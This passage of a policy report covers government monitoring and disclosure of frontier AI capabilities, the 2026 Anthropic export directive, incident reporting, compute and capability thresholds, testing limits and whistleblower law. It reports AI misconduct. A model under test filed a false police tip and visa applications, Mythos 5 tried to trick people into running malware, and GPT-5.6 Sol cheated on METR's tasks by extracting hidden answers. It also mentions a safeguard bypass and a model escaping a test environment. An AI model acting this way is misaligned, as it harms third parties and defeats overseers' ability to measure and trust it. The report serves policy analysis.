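| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| What the government learns | Training under way or planned; who holds the model weights and how they protect them; results of safety tests | Whatever its own testers find |
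| When | Continually, starting before training | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Large computing clusters | Owners report their location and total power | No duty |

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation.

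The government's main loss was early notice. Under Biden's order, a company planning a very large training run had to tell officials before it started. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, which officials could compare with the companies' training plans. None of the three state laws requires either kind of report. The government also lost leverage over companies that prefer not to cooperate.

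The loss was smaller than the order's text suggests. Companies wrote the reports themselves, and the regular quarterly system never started. The order set no deadline for reporting incidents, so officials might not have learned about July's attack on Hugging Face any sooner under it. Trump's order is also stronger in one respect, because testers who can use a model may discover things that its developer missed.

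Revoking the order did not repeal the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, another president could try to restore the duty by signing a new order, and the next president could remove it just as quickly.

### What governments keep to themselves

A defence ministry that reveals what its AI can and cannot do tells an opponent what to prepare for and where to attack. An intelligence agency that uses a model to break into a foreign network will probably lose access once the target learns how it got in. Similar worries complicate arms control between rivals.

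Governments also have more to keep secret as they adopt AI themselves. Three days after his June order, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. By that time, the Secretary of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Daily Signal noted. The public learned about the NSA's use of the model from a news report, not from the agency.

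Secrecy can also hide mistakes. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* cited a CNN report from September that a US military AI system had wrongly identified nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship. Military aircraft reportedly took off before officials noticed the error. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, the incident was more dangerous than most that companies disclosed in 2026, and no state law would have required anyone to report it.

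The main disclosure rules leave these uses out. The EU AI Act exempts military, defence and national security systems, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them, but only if the systems are used for nothing else. If an army also lends a system to the police for ordinary crime, the Act covers it. Even then the public may learn little, because the Act provides for police, migration and border agencies to register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that only officials can read.

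President Trump's Executive Order 13960 has required American agencies to list their uses of AI since 2020, and they reported more than 1,700 uses for 2024. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish such lists, and other agencies leave out national security systems, so the public lists could include software that sorts benefit claims but not a model that looks for ways into foreign computers.

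### A precedent from software flaws

The US government already has a procedure for deciding when to disclose a secret of this kind. Its agencies sometimes find flaws in widely used software that the manufacturer does not know about. An agency can tell the manufacturer, which can then fix the flaw and protect everyone who uses the software, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy.

The White House published the rules for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in 2017:

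1. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies within one business day.
2. Agencies with an interest in the flaw say so within five business days and discuss whether to reveal it.
3. A board with members from intelligence, defence and civilian departments, including Commerce and the Treasury, decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
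4. If the board decides to reveal the flaw, the government tries to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If not, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

The members consider how many people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely an enemy is to find it, and how useful it is for spying. Keeping a flaw secret can go badly wrong. The NSA reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before thieves obtained its hacking tool and published it. In May 2017 other attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

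An official who learns that a new model can break into well-defended networks faces a similar choice. Warning hospitals and power companies would help them prepare, while silence would let the NSA use the model before its targets improved their defences. But unlike a software flaw, which the manufacturer can usually patch, a model's general ability to break into networks can't be patched in the same way. One capable model may also find thousands of flaws, too many for a board to discuss one by one.

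The process exempts some flaws that agencies learn about from partners or use in sensitive operations. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023 but did not say how many it kept secret. Still, the rules are public, and departments that do not spy have a vote. No comparable public procedure governs what officials do with a secret about an AI model's capabilities.

### The June directive

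On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

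According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, as Anthropic understood it, the government issued the directive because officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of this. According to Anthropic, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

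Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot check its account against the government's. When asked about the decision in Congress in July, Kessler said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. S&P Global reported that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision, because this type of letter does not require a review.

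The letter is called an "is-informed" letter because the government uses it to inform one company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that extending export controls to AI models and access to them is unprecedented. Ten days earlier, Trump had written that nothing in the main testing section of his order authorised a mandatory licensing requirement. Lutnick used a different law, so he did not contradict the order's wording, but the effect on Anthropic was much the same as that of a mandatory licensing requirement.

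On 26 June Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. In his letter he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, citing a new assessment of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

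Officials had some reason to stay silent on 12 June, since publicly describing a working bypass would have helped others copy it. That does not explain why they told Anthropic so little, or why they published no account after lifting the controls. Other developers still do not know what kind of finding would bring them a similar letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. This may persuade more of them to join, but it also gives developers a reason not to tell the government about weaknesses they discover in their own safeguards.

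Early access had not prevented the surprise. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

### A defence official and the incident channel

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's new term for AI. Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and 20 visa applications that a model under test had submitted to the State Department, the task force told developers to report such incidents immediately. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but its statement apparently named no penalty and no way of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

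The task force then put Emil Michael in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Michael is Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, a senior post in the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War.

There are practical arguments for choosing him. A break-in by an AI agent can look like an attack by a foreign state. The Defense Department includes the NSA, which is well placed to tell the two apart. The department also has secure ways to store sensitive reports.

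But Michael had spent much of the year fighting one of the companies that would have to use the channel. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic's chief executive of having a "God complex" in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. A four-page memo he wrote in March supplied the government's whole rationale for blacklisting Anthropic. In August a federal judge voided the blacklist and called the justification "slim" (MINT Research, 2026), but a second designation remained before an appeals court. Anthropic's lawyers might reasonably ask whether the government would use a candid report about a model that escaped control to justify further action against the company.

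His department is also a customer. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Pentagon leaders had realised earlier in the year how much they depended on Anthropic's models and saw a risk in losing access to them. A report on how a model got out of a secure test environment would warn a regulator, but it could also interest the government's own hackers. In the process for software flaws, civilian departments have a vote when those interests conflict. Public accounts of the incident channel don't mention a similar arrangement.

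The day after Michael's appointment, the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary guidance that is broader than the state laws in one important way. Hoefer explains that it covers any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It also covers near misses. But the guidance concerns actions rather than capabilities, so a model that showed extraordinary hacking skill at its testers' request would produce no incident to report.

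Clayton has said the task force is considering making reports mandatory. Its recommendations are due 120 days after its creation, around the start of February 2027.

### Governments that publish

Britain has shown that a government can reveal a good deal without giving away its secrets. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of a British intelligence agency, reported how quickly public models were getting better at attacking a simulated company network, without explaining how to carry out an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 18 months the best models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt.

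The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published findings that embarrassed an American company. According to Transformer, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried during a test to trick real people into approving and running malware in real open-source software. AISI urged caution in interpreting the episode and admitted it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

On 23 July, the US government and AISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two governments also reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

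Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing only weeks earlier, so the pause was not complete. The exception is convenient, because a report on the weaknesses of a Chinese model does an American administration little harm and may help American companies. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that its reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and that open findings help other researchers. Britain has less at stake than the United States when it criticises American models, because it hosts few of the companies that build them.

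Security officials can also want to know more. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By May 2026 the same administration was signing testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, largely because the models had become so capable, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Rivalry with China had at first discouraged officials from asking questions, but once models could find serious flaws in American software, officials had a security reason to ask them.

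Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the power to collect such information before they decide how to regulate, because hiring staff and building secure systems takes years. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, which is probably too optimistic for compulsory reports because companies could lose a lot from a leak. Early preparation would at least reduce the staffing problem.

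### Confidential reports and secret rules

Confidential reporting is a compromise that solves part of the problem, because it can warn officials without informing a company's rivals. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

Biden's order kept companies' answers confidential, but the questions, the legal power behind them and the computing threshold were public. Under the 2026 framework, the threshold for testing is classified, and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it. The rest of the framework is unclassified, but the White House decided not to publish it. An official said that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

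That also left out smaller developers and allied governments. Smaller developers did not know whether the framework covered their models, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some might not volunteer for a scheme they knew so little about. Allied governments could not tell whether they would count as "trusted partners" with early access, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Leaked details suggest that outside criticism would have been useful. Companies were reportedly encouraged to hand over a model as close to release as possible, and their employees then had to stop using it. As Transformer points out, a company might respond by running earlier, less safe versions internally.

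Confidential reporting moves much of the secrecy from the company to the state. If a developer reported that its model could hack into power stations, officials might order a fix, warn the electricity companies or start using the model themselves. Outsiders could not tell which they had chosen, or whether anyone had read the report.

The remedy does not require publishing the reports. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank sceptical of heavy regulation, accepts that there may be good reason to classify the test but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants much stricter rules, made nearly the same complaint. A reporting law could borrow from the process for software flaws by requiring the government to publish its thresholds and procedures and to give a vote to officials whose agencies do not use the models.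 It could improve on that process by also requiring a yearly count of how many reports officials received, acted on and withheld.

Companies would have little reason to resist publication of the rules, since their answers would stay confidential and they would know the rules in advance. The White House would lose the most, because it could no longer change the rules in private. A group of Democratic senators has demanded access to the framework, and a think tank has requested it under freedom of information law, but a president can replace a framework soon after releasing it. A statute would be harder to change, so Congress probably has to make the decision to publish the rules.

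## Why capabilities are hard to monitor

Even a government that wanted the information, and had public rules for handling it, would need a way to find out what a model can do. A developer can see every number inside its model, but nobody can determine the model's abilities by reading those numbers, so testers give the model tasks and infer its abilities from the results.

Success on a capability test is fairly good evidence of the capability, because a model that breaks into a test network, for example, can probably break into similar networks elsewhere. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have given it poor tools, unclear instructions or too few attempts. Bringing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call "elicitation", takes time and expertise.

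A test can miss a capability simply because the testers made too few attempts. In their joint assessment in July, the American and British governments found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a team that made only five attempts would have had a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing no success at all. The team would have needed 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, whereas a criminal with a copy of the model can keep trying for weeks.

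Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so a reassuring result deserves more suspicion than an alarming one.

### Three results for one model

METR (2026) ran into several of these problems in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

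The model often broke the rules. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
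| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts the test |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is this high because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

Each way of counting measures something slightly different. A company that wants to know whether the model can do a week of honest engineering should count cheating as failure. An official worried about hacking might learn more from the cheating, since finding a hidden answer takes some skill. But METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes that the prompts and exact task wording can change how often a model cheats.

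METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside check is less independent when it relies partly on the developer's own scores.

Testing AI models is becoming more work as they take on longer tasks. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether it made the right booking. They now need to examine every step, because checking only the booking would miss a serious mistake along the way.

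### Why laws count computing power

Most disclosure laws initially avoid these difficulties by setting a threshold for the amount of computing used in training instead of for what the model can do. A developer can calculate that amount before training starts. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. An official could roughly check the figure against the number of chips and the electricity bill.

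Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so computing serves as a stand-in for capability. It becomes a worse one over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the yearly factor is g, a tenfold fall takes this long:

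years = 1 / log10(g)

The table uses both ends of Barnett's range and two values in between.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for a tenfold fall | Operations needed in two years for what takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act about nine months before it was due to take effect. In that time, the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.3 to 22. The European threshold for computation is a tenth of the American one, so it covers a given capability for seven months to two years longer.

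Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He worries about an extreme case, in which a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. For now, the largest companies keep increasing both their computing power and their efficiency, so their best models are likely to stay above the threshold. The threshold is more likely to miss companies a year or two behind, and small models that are unusually good for their size.

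Thresholds based on training compute have already had trouble with small models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example from after Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. OpenAI had a new model, o1, that worked through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. The smaller version would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

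As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also start to cover ordinary models that nobody considers dangerous. Legislators could raise the threshold to exclude them, but that would also exempt more small, capable models. Lowering it would cover more of those capable models but also more of the ordinary ones, so no single threshold solves both problems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training is becoming harder to define. Companies now use existing models to write training data for new ones, and they restart runs that fail. A law has to say whether the computing used for these purposes counts toward its threshold. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the law might have to count all the computing the model ever uses. Each state could answer differently, and a company near the threshold would choose the most convenient way of counting.

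### Thresholds based on capability or company size

A law could instead apply to any model with a particular dangerous ability. President Trump's June order does this with a classified threshold for hacking skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets that threshold and decides which models meet it. No outside expert could catch a mistake.

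Capability thresholds also discourage testing, because a bad result can bring a company under a stricter law. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse because the public still depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company can calculate it without setting the model any tasks, which avoids some of the problems with tools and prompts. But scores would be comparable only if companies used the same text and method, and a single score would not show whether a model was good at poetry or at breaking into networks. OpenAI accepts that regulators would also need other tests.

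Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. Their sample law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing advanced, general-purpose AI. They compare this with finance, where regulators supervise whole banks because products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the bank can make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products that change little after manufacture.

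A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, and legislators can understand spending without knowing how training works. Regulating the whole company also covers dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, a spy stealing a training method, or dozens of small models together doing something none could do alone.

| Threshold | What an official has to check | Who is likely to escape |
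|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Chips, running time and what counts as training | Developers of small or efficient models |
| Tested capability | Results that depend on the tester's effort | Developers that test little |
| Company spending | Financial accounts | Small teams with a dangerous model |

Spending is the easiest of these to check, because companies already keep accounts that auditors read. The main weakness is that a small team could download an open model and modify it cheaply, spending far less than $1 billion. That gap may be acceptable for reporting rules, since a regulator could not track every small team anyway, but it would be serious for a ban on dangerous models.

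The American state laws apply their heavier duties only to developers that pass both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also requires developers to pass two thresholds, but replaces revenue with spending of $100 million a year on training. The financial thresholds spare small companies the heavier duties, but a rich company also avoids them if it trains only highly efficient models below 10^26 operations. The plan would have the regulator review the computing threshold regularly and replace it with a definition based on capability once a workable one exists. It would be simpler to cover any developer that spends enough, however much computing it uses to train its models.

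### What a test before release misses

Many proposals focus on testing a model in the days before its release, when it is finished and the company wants something from the government. But by then the company may have used the model internally for months, and the most capable internal models can be well ahead of those on sale. ARI therefore counts internal use as deployment, so its safety standards and examinations would also apply to unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The developer could make money or do damage without ever releasing the model.

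A model can also become more capable after release if the developer trains it further or customers connect it to new tools. Two models that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together, for example if one is good at carrying out long plans and the other has knowledge that the first lacks. Under OpenAI's plan for federal law, some later versions would need a new evaluation, but the plan doesn't specify how large a change should require one.

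Extra computing at the time of use has a similar effect. Many current models do better when they have longer to work on a problem, so a test that allows $10 of computing per task may not reveal what the same model could do with $1,000, and testers cannot afford to try every budget. The expense would also limit misuse, and Barnett notes that anyone who needed very large amounts of computing might have to use big data centres that governments could watch.

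The most difficult case is a model that helps to build its successor. A test may show that the model is a competent programmer without showing how much faster the company's research has become since adopting it. If AI systems find more efficient ways to train models, the computing thresholds will also become outdated sooner. An official would need to observe the company's work over several months, not just visit before each release.

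### Quarterly reports on automated research

ARI proposes regular reports for this purpose, modelled on those that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission:

1. Every three months, each covered developer tells the government how far AI systems have taken over its research. The main figures are ones an examiner could check against records, such as the share of computing that goes to work AI systems do on their own.
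2. The developer also reports how much of that work people review, and whether reviewers have the time and information to judge it and the power to stop it.
3. If automation changes materially between reports, the developer files a notice within four business days of discovering the change.
4. The government keeps the filings confidential and publishes a combined report every year. The public also gets summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight.

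Suppose in March a company devotes 20% of its research computing to AI systems working alone, and its staff review 10% of the systems' output. By mid-May the systems use 45% of the computing and staff review 2% of the output. With quarterly reports alone, officials would not find out until July. With the four-day notice, they would find out in May, when they could still ask the company to hire more reviewers or slow down.

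Asking a company to report its computing is a better way to monitor AI research than asking how dangerous its models are, because an examiner can compare the report with records the company already keeps. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but would protect companies that correct honest mistakes. No company would be penalised merely for reporting an alarming fact, so companies would have less reason to write vague reports.

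The figures could still mislead. A more efficient model can do twice as much research with the same computing, so progress could be rapid even if the share stayed steady. The share would also fall if the company started a large training run, even if its AI researchers were as busy as before. ARI also allows companies to estimate how many hours of human research the AI systems replaced, but only as a supplement, because outsiders could not easily check the estimate.

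The four-day rule also depends on what counts as a material change, which ARI leaves to a regulator to define. That definition may take a long time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies have to report. There is also no agreed way to measure how close AI is to improving itself, but quarterly reporting can start without one because a series of imperfect figures can still show a trend.

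### The staff and money to check

Monitoring AI capabilities requires people to read companies' reports and run tests. Shortly after President Biden's 2023 executive order, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, argued that no US agency was well placed or well enough funded to audit AI systems. It also warned that disclosure rules only work if an agency has the expertise to check what companies tell it.

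CAISI, the main American testing body (which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has since gained agreements with the largest developers but remains small. The Associated Press puts its funding at $10 million a year, while *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, puts it at $15 million.

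In November, CAISI still had no permanent director and still was not publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening while the reports stay unpublished.

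According to the same report, the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is about eight times the American centre's, which would make it roughly $80 million. AISI is also freer to publish, and has done so most notably with its findings on Anthropic's Mythos 5. But it relies on companies' cooperation, so a developer could withdraw access after an unwelcome report.

The European Commission can evaluate an AI model even if the company objects, but its AI Office doesn't yet have enough testers to use that power regularly. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts, and the office has many duties besides testing the most advanced models.

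Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, and the conservative America First Policy Institute supports the same figure. The money would help, but the Institute for Security and Technology expects the shortage of experts to be a tighter limit than computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. AI companies pay these experts much more than the government does. Many of them have worked for the companies, so an agency that hires them also needs rules on conflicts of interest.

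Private evaluators could do some of the monitoring. iDNES, a Czech news site, reported on 4 December that the companies in the White House accord had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. But companies can limit what such auditors see or stop using them. Even METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams before it published its results on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information.

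The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on AI companies for funding. The Institute for Security and Technology questions why the government should rely on private auditors when there are only about five leading developers. ARI agrees that government examiners should do the work at first, but doubts that they could keep up as the industry grows. Its plan covers five kinds of risk, so six developers would need 30 sets of tests per round.

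### A compulsory test that can lapse

These numbers matter under OpenAI's plan for federal law, which would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI is ready to do the work. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for lack of staff or any other reason, the company could release the model without penalty.

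Suppose CAISI can evaluate three models at a time and needs the full 30 days that the law allows. If five companies submit models in the same week, two will reach the public untested, even though the test is compulsory. This could happen without any planning, because competition often leads companies to release models close together. CAISI would therefore be most likely to miss its deadlines when the technology was moving fastest.

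The deadline has a reasonable purpose, since without one an understaffed or hostile agency could hold up a product indefinitely. Sexton notes that new models appear every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. But the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission. Congress could also limit the number of extensions and charge developers a fee for each evaluation, as New York charges them for its new office. The fees would pay for enough testers to avoid delays to the developers' own products.

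### Employees as a source of information

Informants, as well as outside testers, can reveal what a model does. According to Sexton, the June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 followed a tip from another company. The tip gave officials information that the government's own testing had not led them to act on.

Employees are often better informed than rivals. A researcher who works with an unreleased model every day may know about a problem months before an examiner could find it. A legal channel for reporting such problems costs the government very little. The channel requires a secure way to receive reports, a few people who can understand them, and a court or agency that can punish employers who retaliate.

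California's SB 53 protects risk staff who report dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. But the law may not protect an engineer with an unrelated job who comes across the same danger, and its protection does not cover talking to journalists. It would probably not have protected the employees who described their companies' unreleased models to Axios.

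The Institute for Security and Technology considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest measures to write, because Congress can copy older laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Under such laws, an employee typically has to show that a report contributed to their dismissal, and the company then has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The institute mainly objects that OpenAI's version protects reports about "severe risks" without defining them. An employee who misjudged which risks qualify could be dismissed and then lose the lawsuit over it.

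Congress could also pay informants. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the money the government collects, but only if the penalties exceed $1 million. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, so under the same rule, someone who reported a single violation would get no reward. Fines would have to be larger for the reward to make up for the salary and shares that an AI researcher might lose by reporting.

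Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sees signs that whistleblower protection and incident reporting could each attract enough votes in the new Congress to override a veto. He says the evidence for this is less clear than it is for other measures, such as tighter export controls.

Whistleblowers cannot replace regular monitoring, because they come forward unpredictably, some will be mistaken or have a grievance, and none can report on a test that nobody ran. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October, whatever the true reason for it, may have made others more cautious. Whistleblowers are most useful to a regulator that can follow up their reports by demanding records or sending an examiner, within the legal limits on searches.

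### Which measures survive imperfect tests

A law that banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring but banned it under either alternative scoring method. The company and the regulator would each have had a reasonable argument, and a court would have had to choose between them. Any rule that bases a ban or large penalty on a single test score will have this problem, which more money for testing would reduce but not eliminate.

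Rules about conduct depend much less on accurate measurement of capabilities. An examiner can establish whether a company kept records of what its models did, ran the tests it had promised and reported an incident on time, even if nobody can say exactly how capable the models are. An examiner can likewise verify reports on how a company divides its computing and how much of its models' work people check. Spending thresholds work well for deciding which companies these rules cover. Computing thresholds can also work if a regulator updates them every year or so, but they are a poor guide to which individual models are dangerous.

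Publishing test results is still worthwhile if companies also have to publish their methods. Readers of METR's report could see all three figures and why they differed. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers might reasonably have concluded that the model was less capable than some of its competitors.

The power to halt a dangerous model is hard to design, because a government may need it before the evidence is clear. Whether the government can act at that point depends largely on who has to prove what. Anthropic's draft bill would make the government show an imminent risk of mass harm, so uncertain test results would usually favour the developer. ARI would also require substantial evidence of severe harm before a court upheld an emergency order. Under its ordinary rules, however, if a company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company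 would have to stop developing or deploying the model until they settled the question. This would sometimes delay a harmless product, but it would also give developers a strong commercial reason to improve the tests.

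## Legal limits on compelled disclosure and inspection

An examiner can enforce a rule about conduct without knowing exactly how capable a model is, but courts could still strike the rule down. Most frontier developers are American, and a company can challenge a US disclosure law on three main constitutional grounds. It can argue that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, or lets officials search its premises without a warrant.

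### When the state can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects companies' right not to speak as well as their right to speak. Governments still routinely require companies to state facts, for example on food labels. How strictly courts review such rules depends on what the company must say.

The leading case for lenient treatment of disclosure requirements is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Ohio required him to mention the costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement. It reasoned that an advertiser has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his own services.

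The Court limited *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the centres did not provide those services and abortion is a controversial subject, and it held that the law was probably unconstitutional. The majority added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. A developer that has to publish its own test results is in a position like the Ohio lawyer's, while one that had to display a state-written message about AI would be closer to the pregnancy centres.

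| Test | What the government has to show | Speech the test usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome | Uncontroversial facts about a company's own goods or services |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Other commercial speech |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Noncommercial speech, including opinions on contested subjects |

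Much of the argument in court is about which test applies, because governments usually win under *Zauderer* and usually lose under strict scrutiny. Most appeals courts apply *Zauderer* even when a law has a purpose other than preventing deception, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

### Reports that call for an opinion

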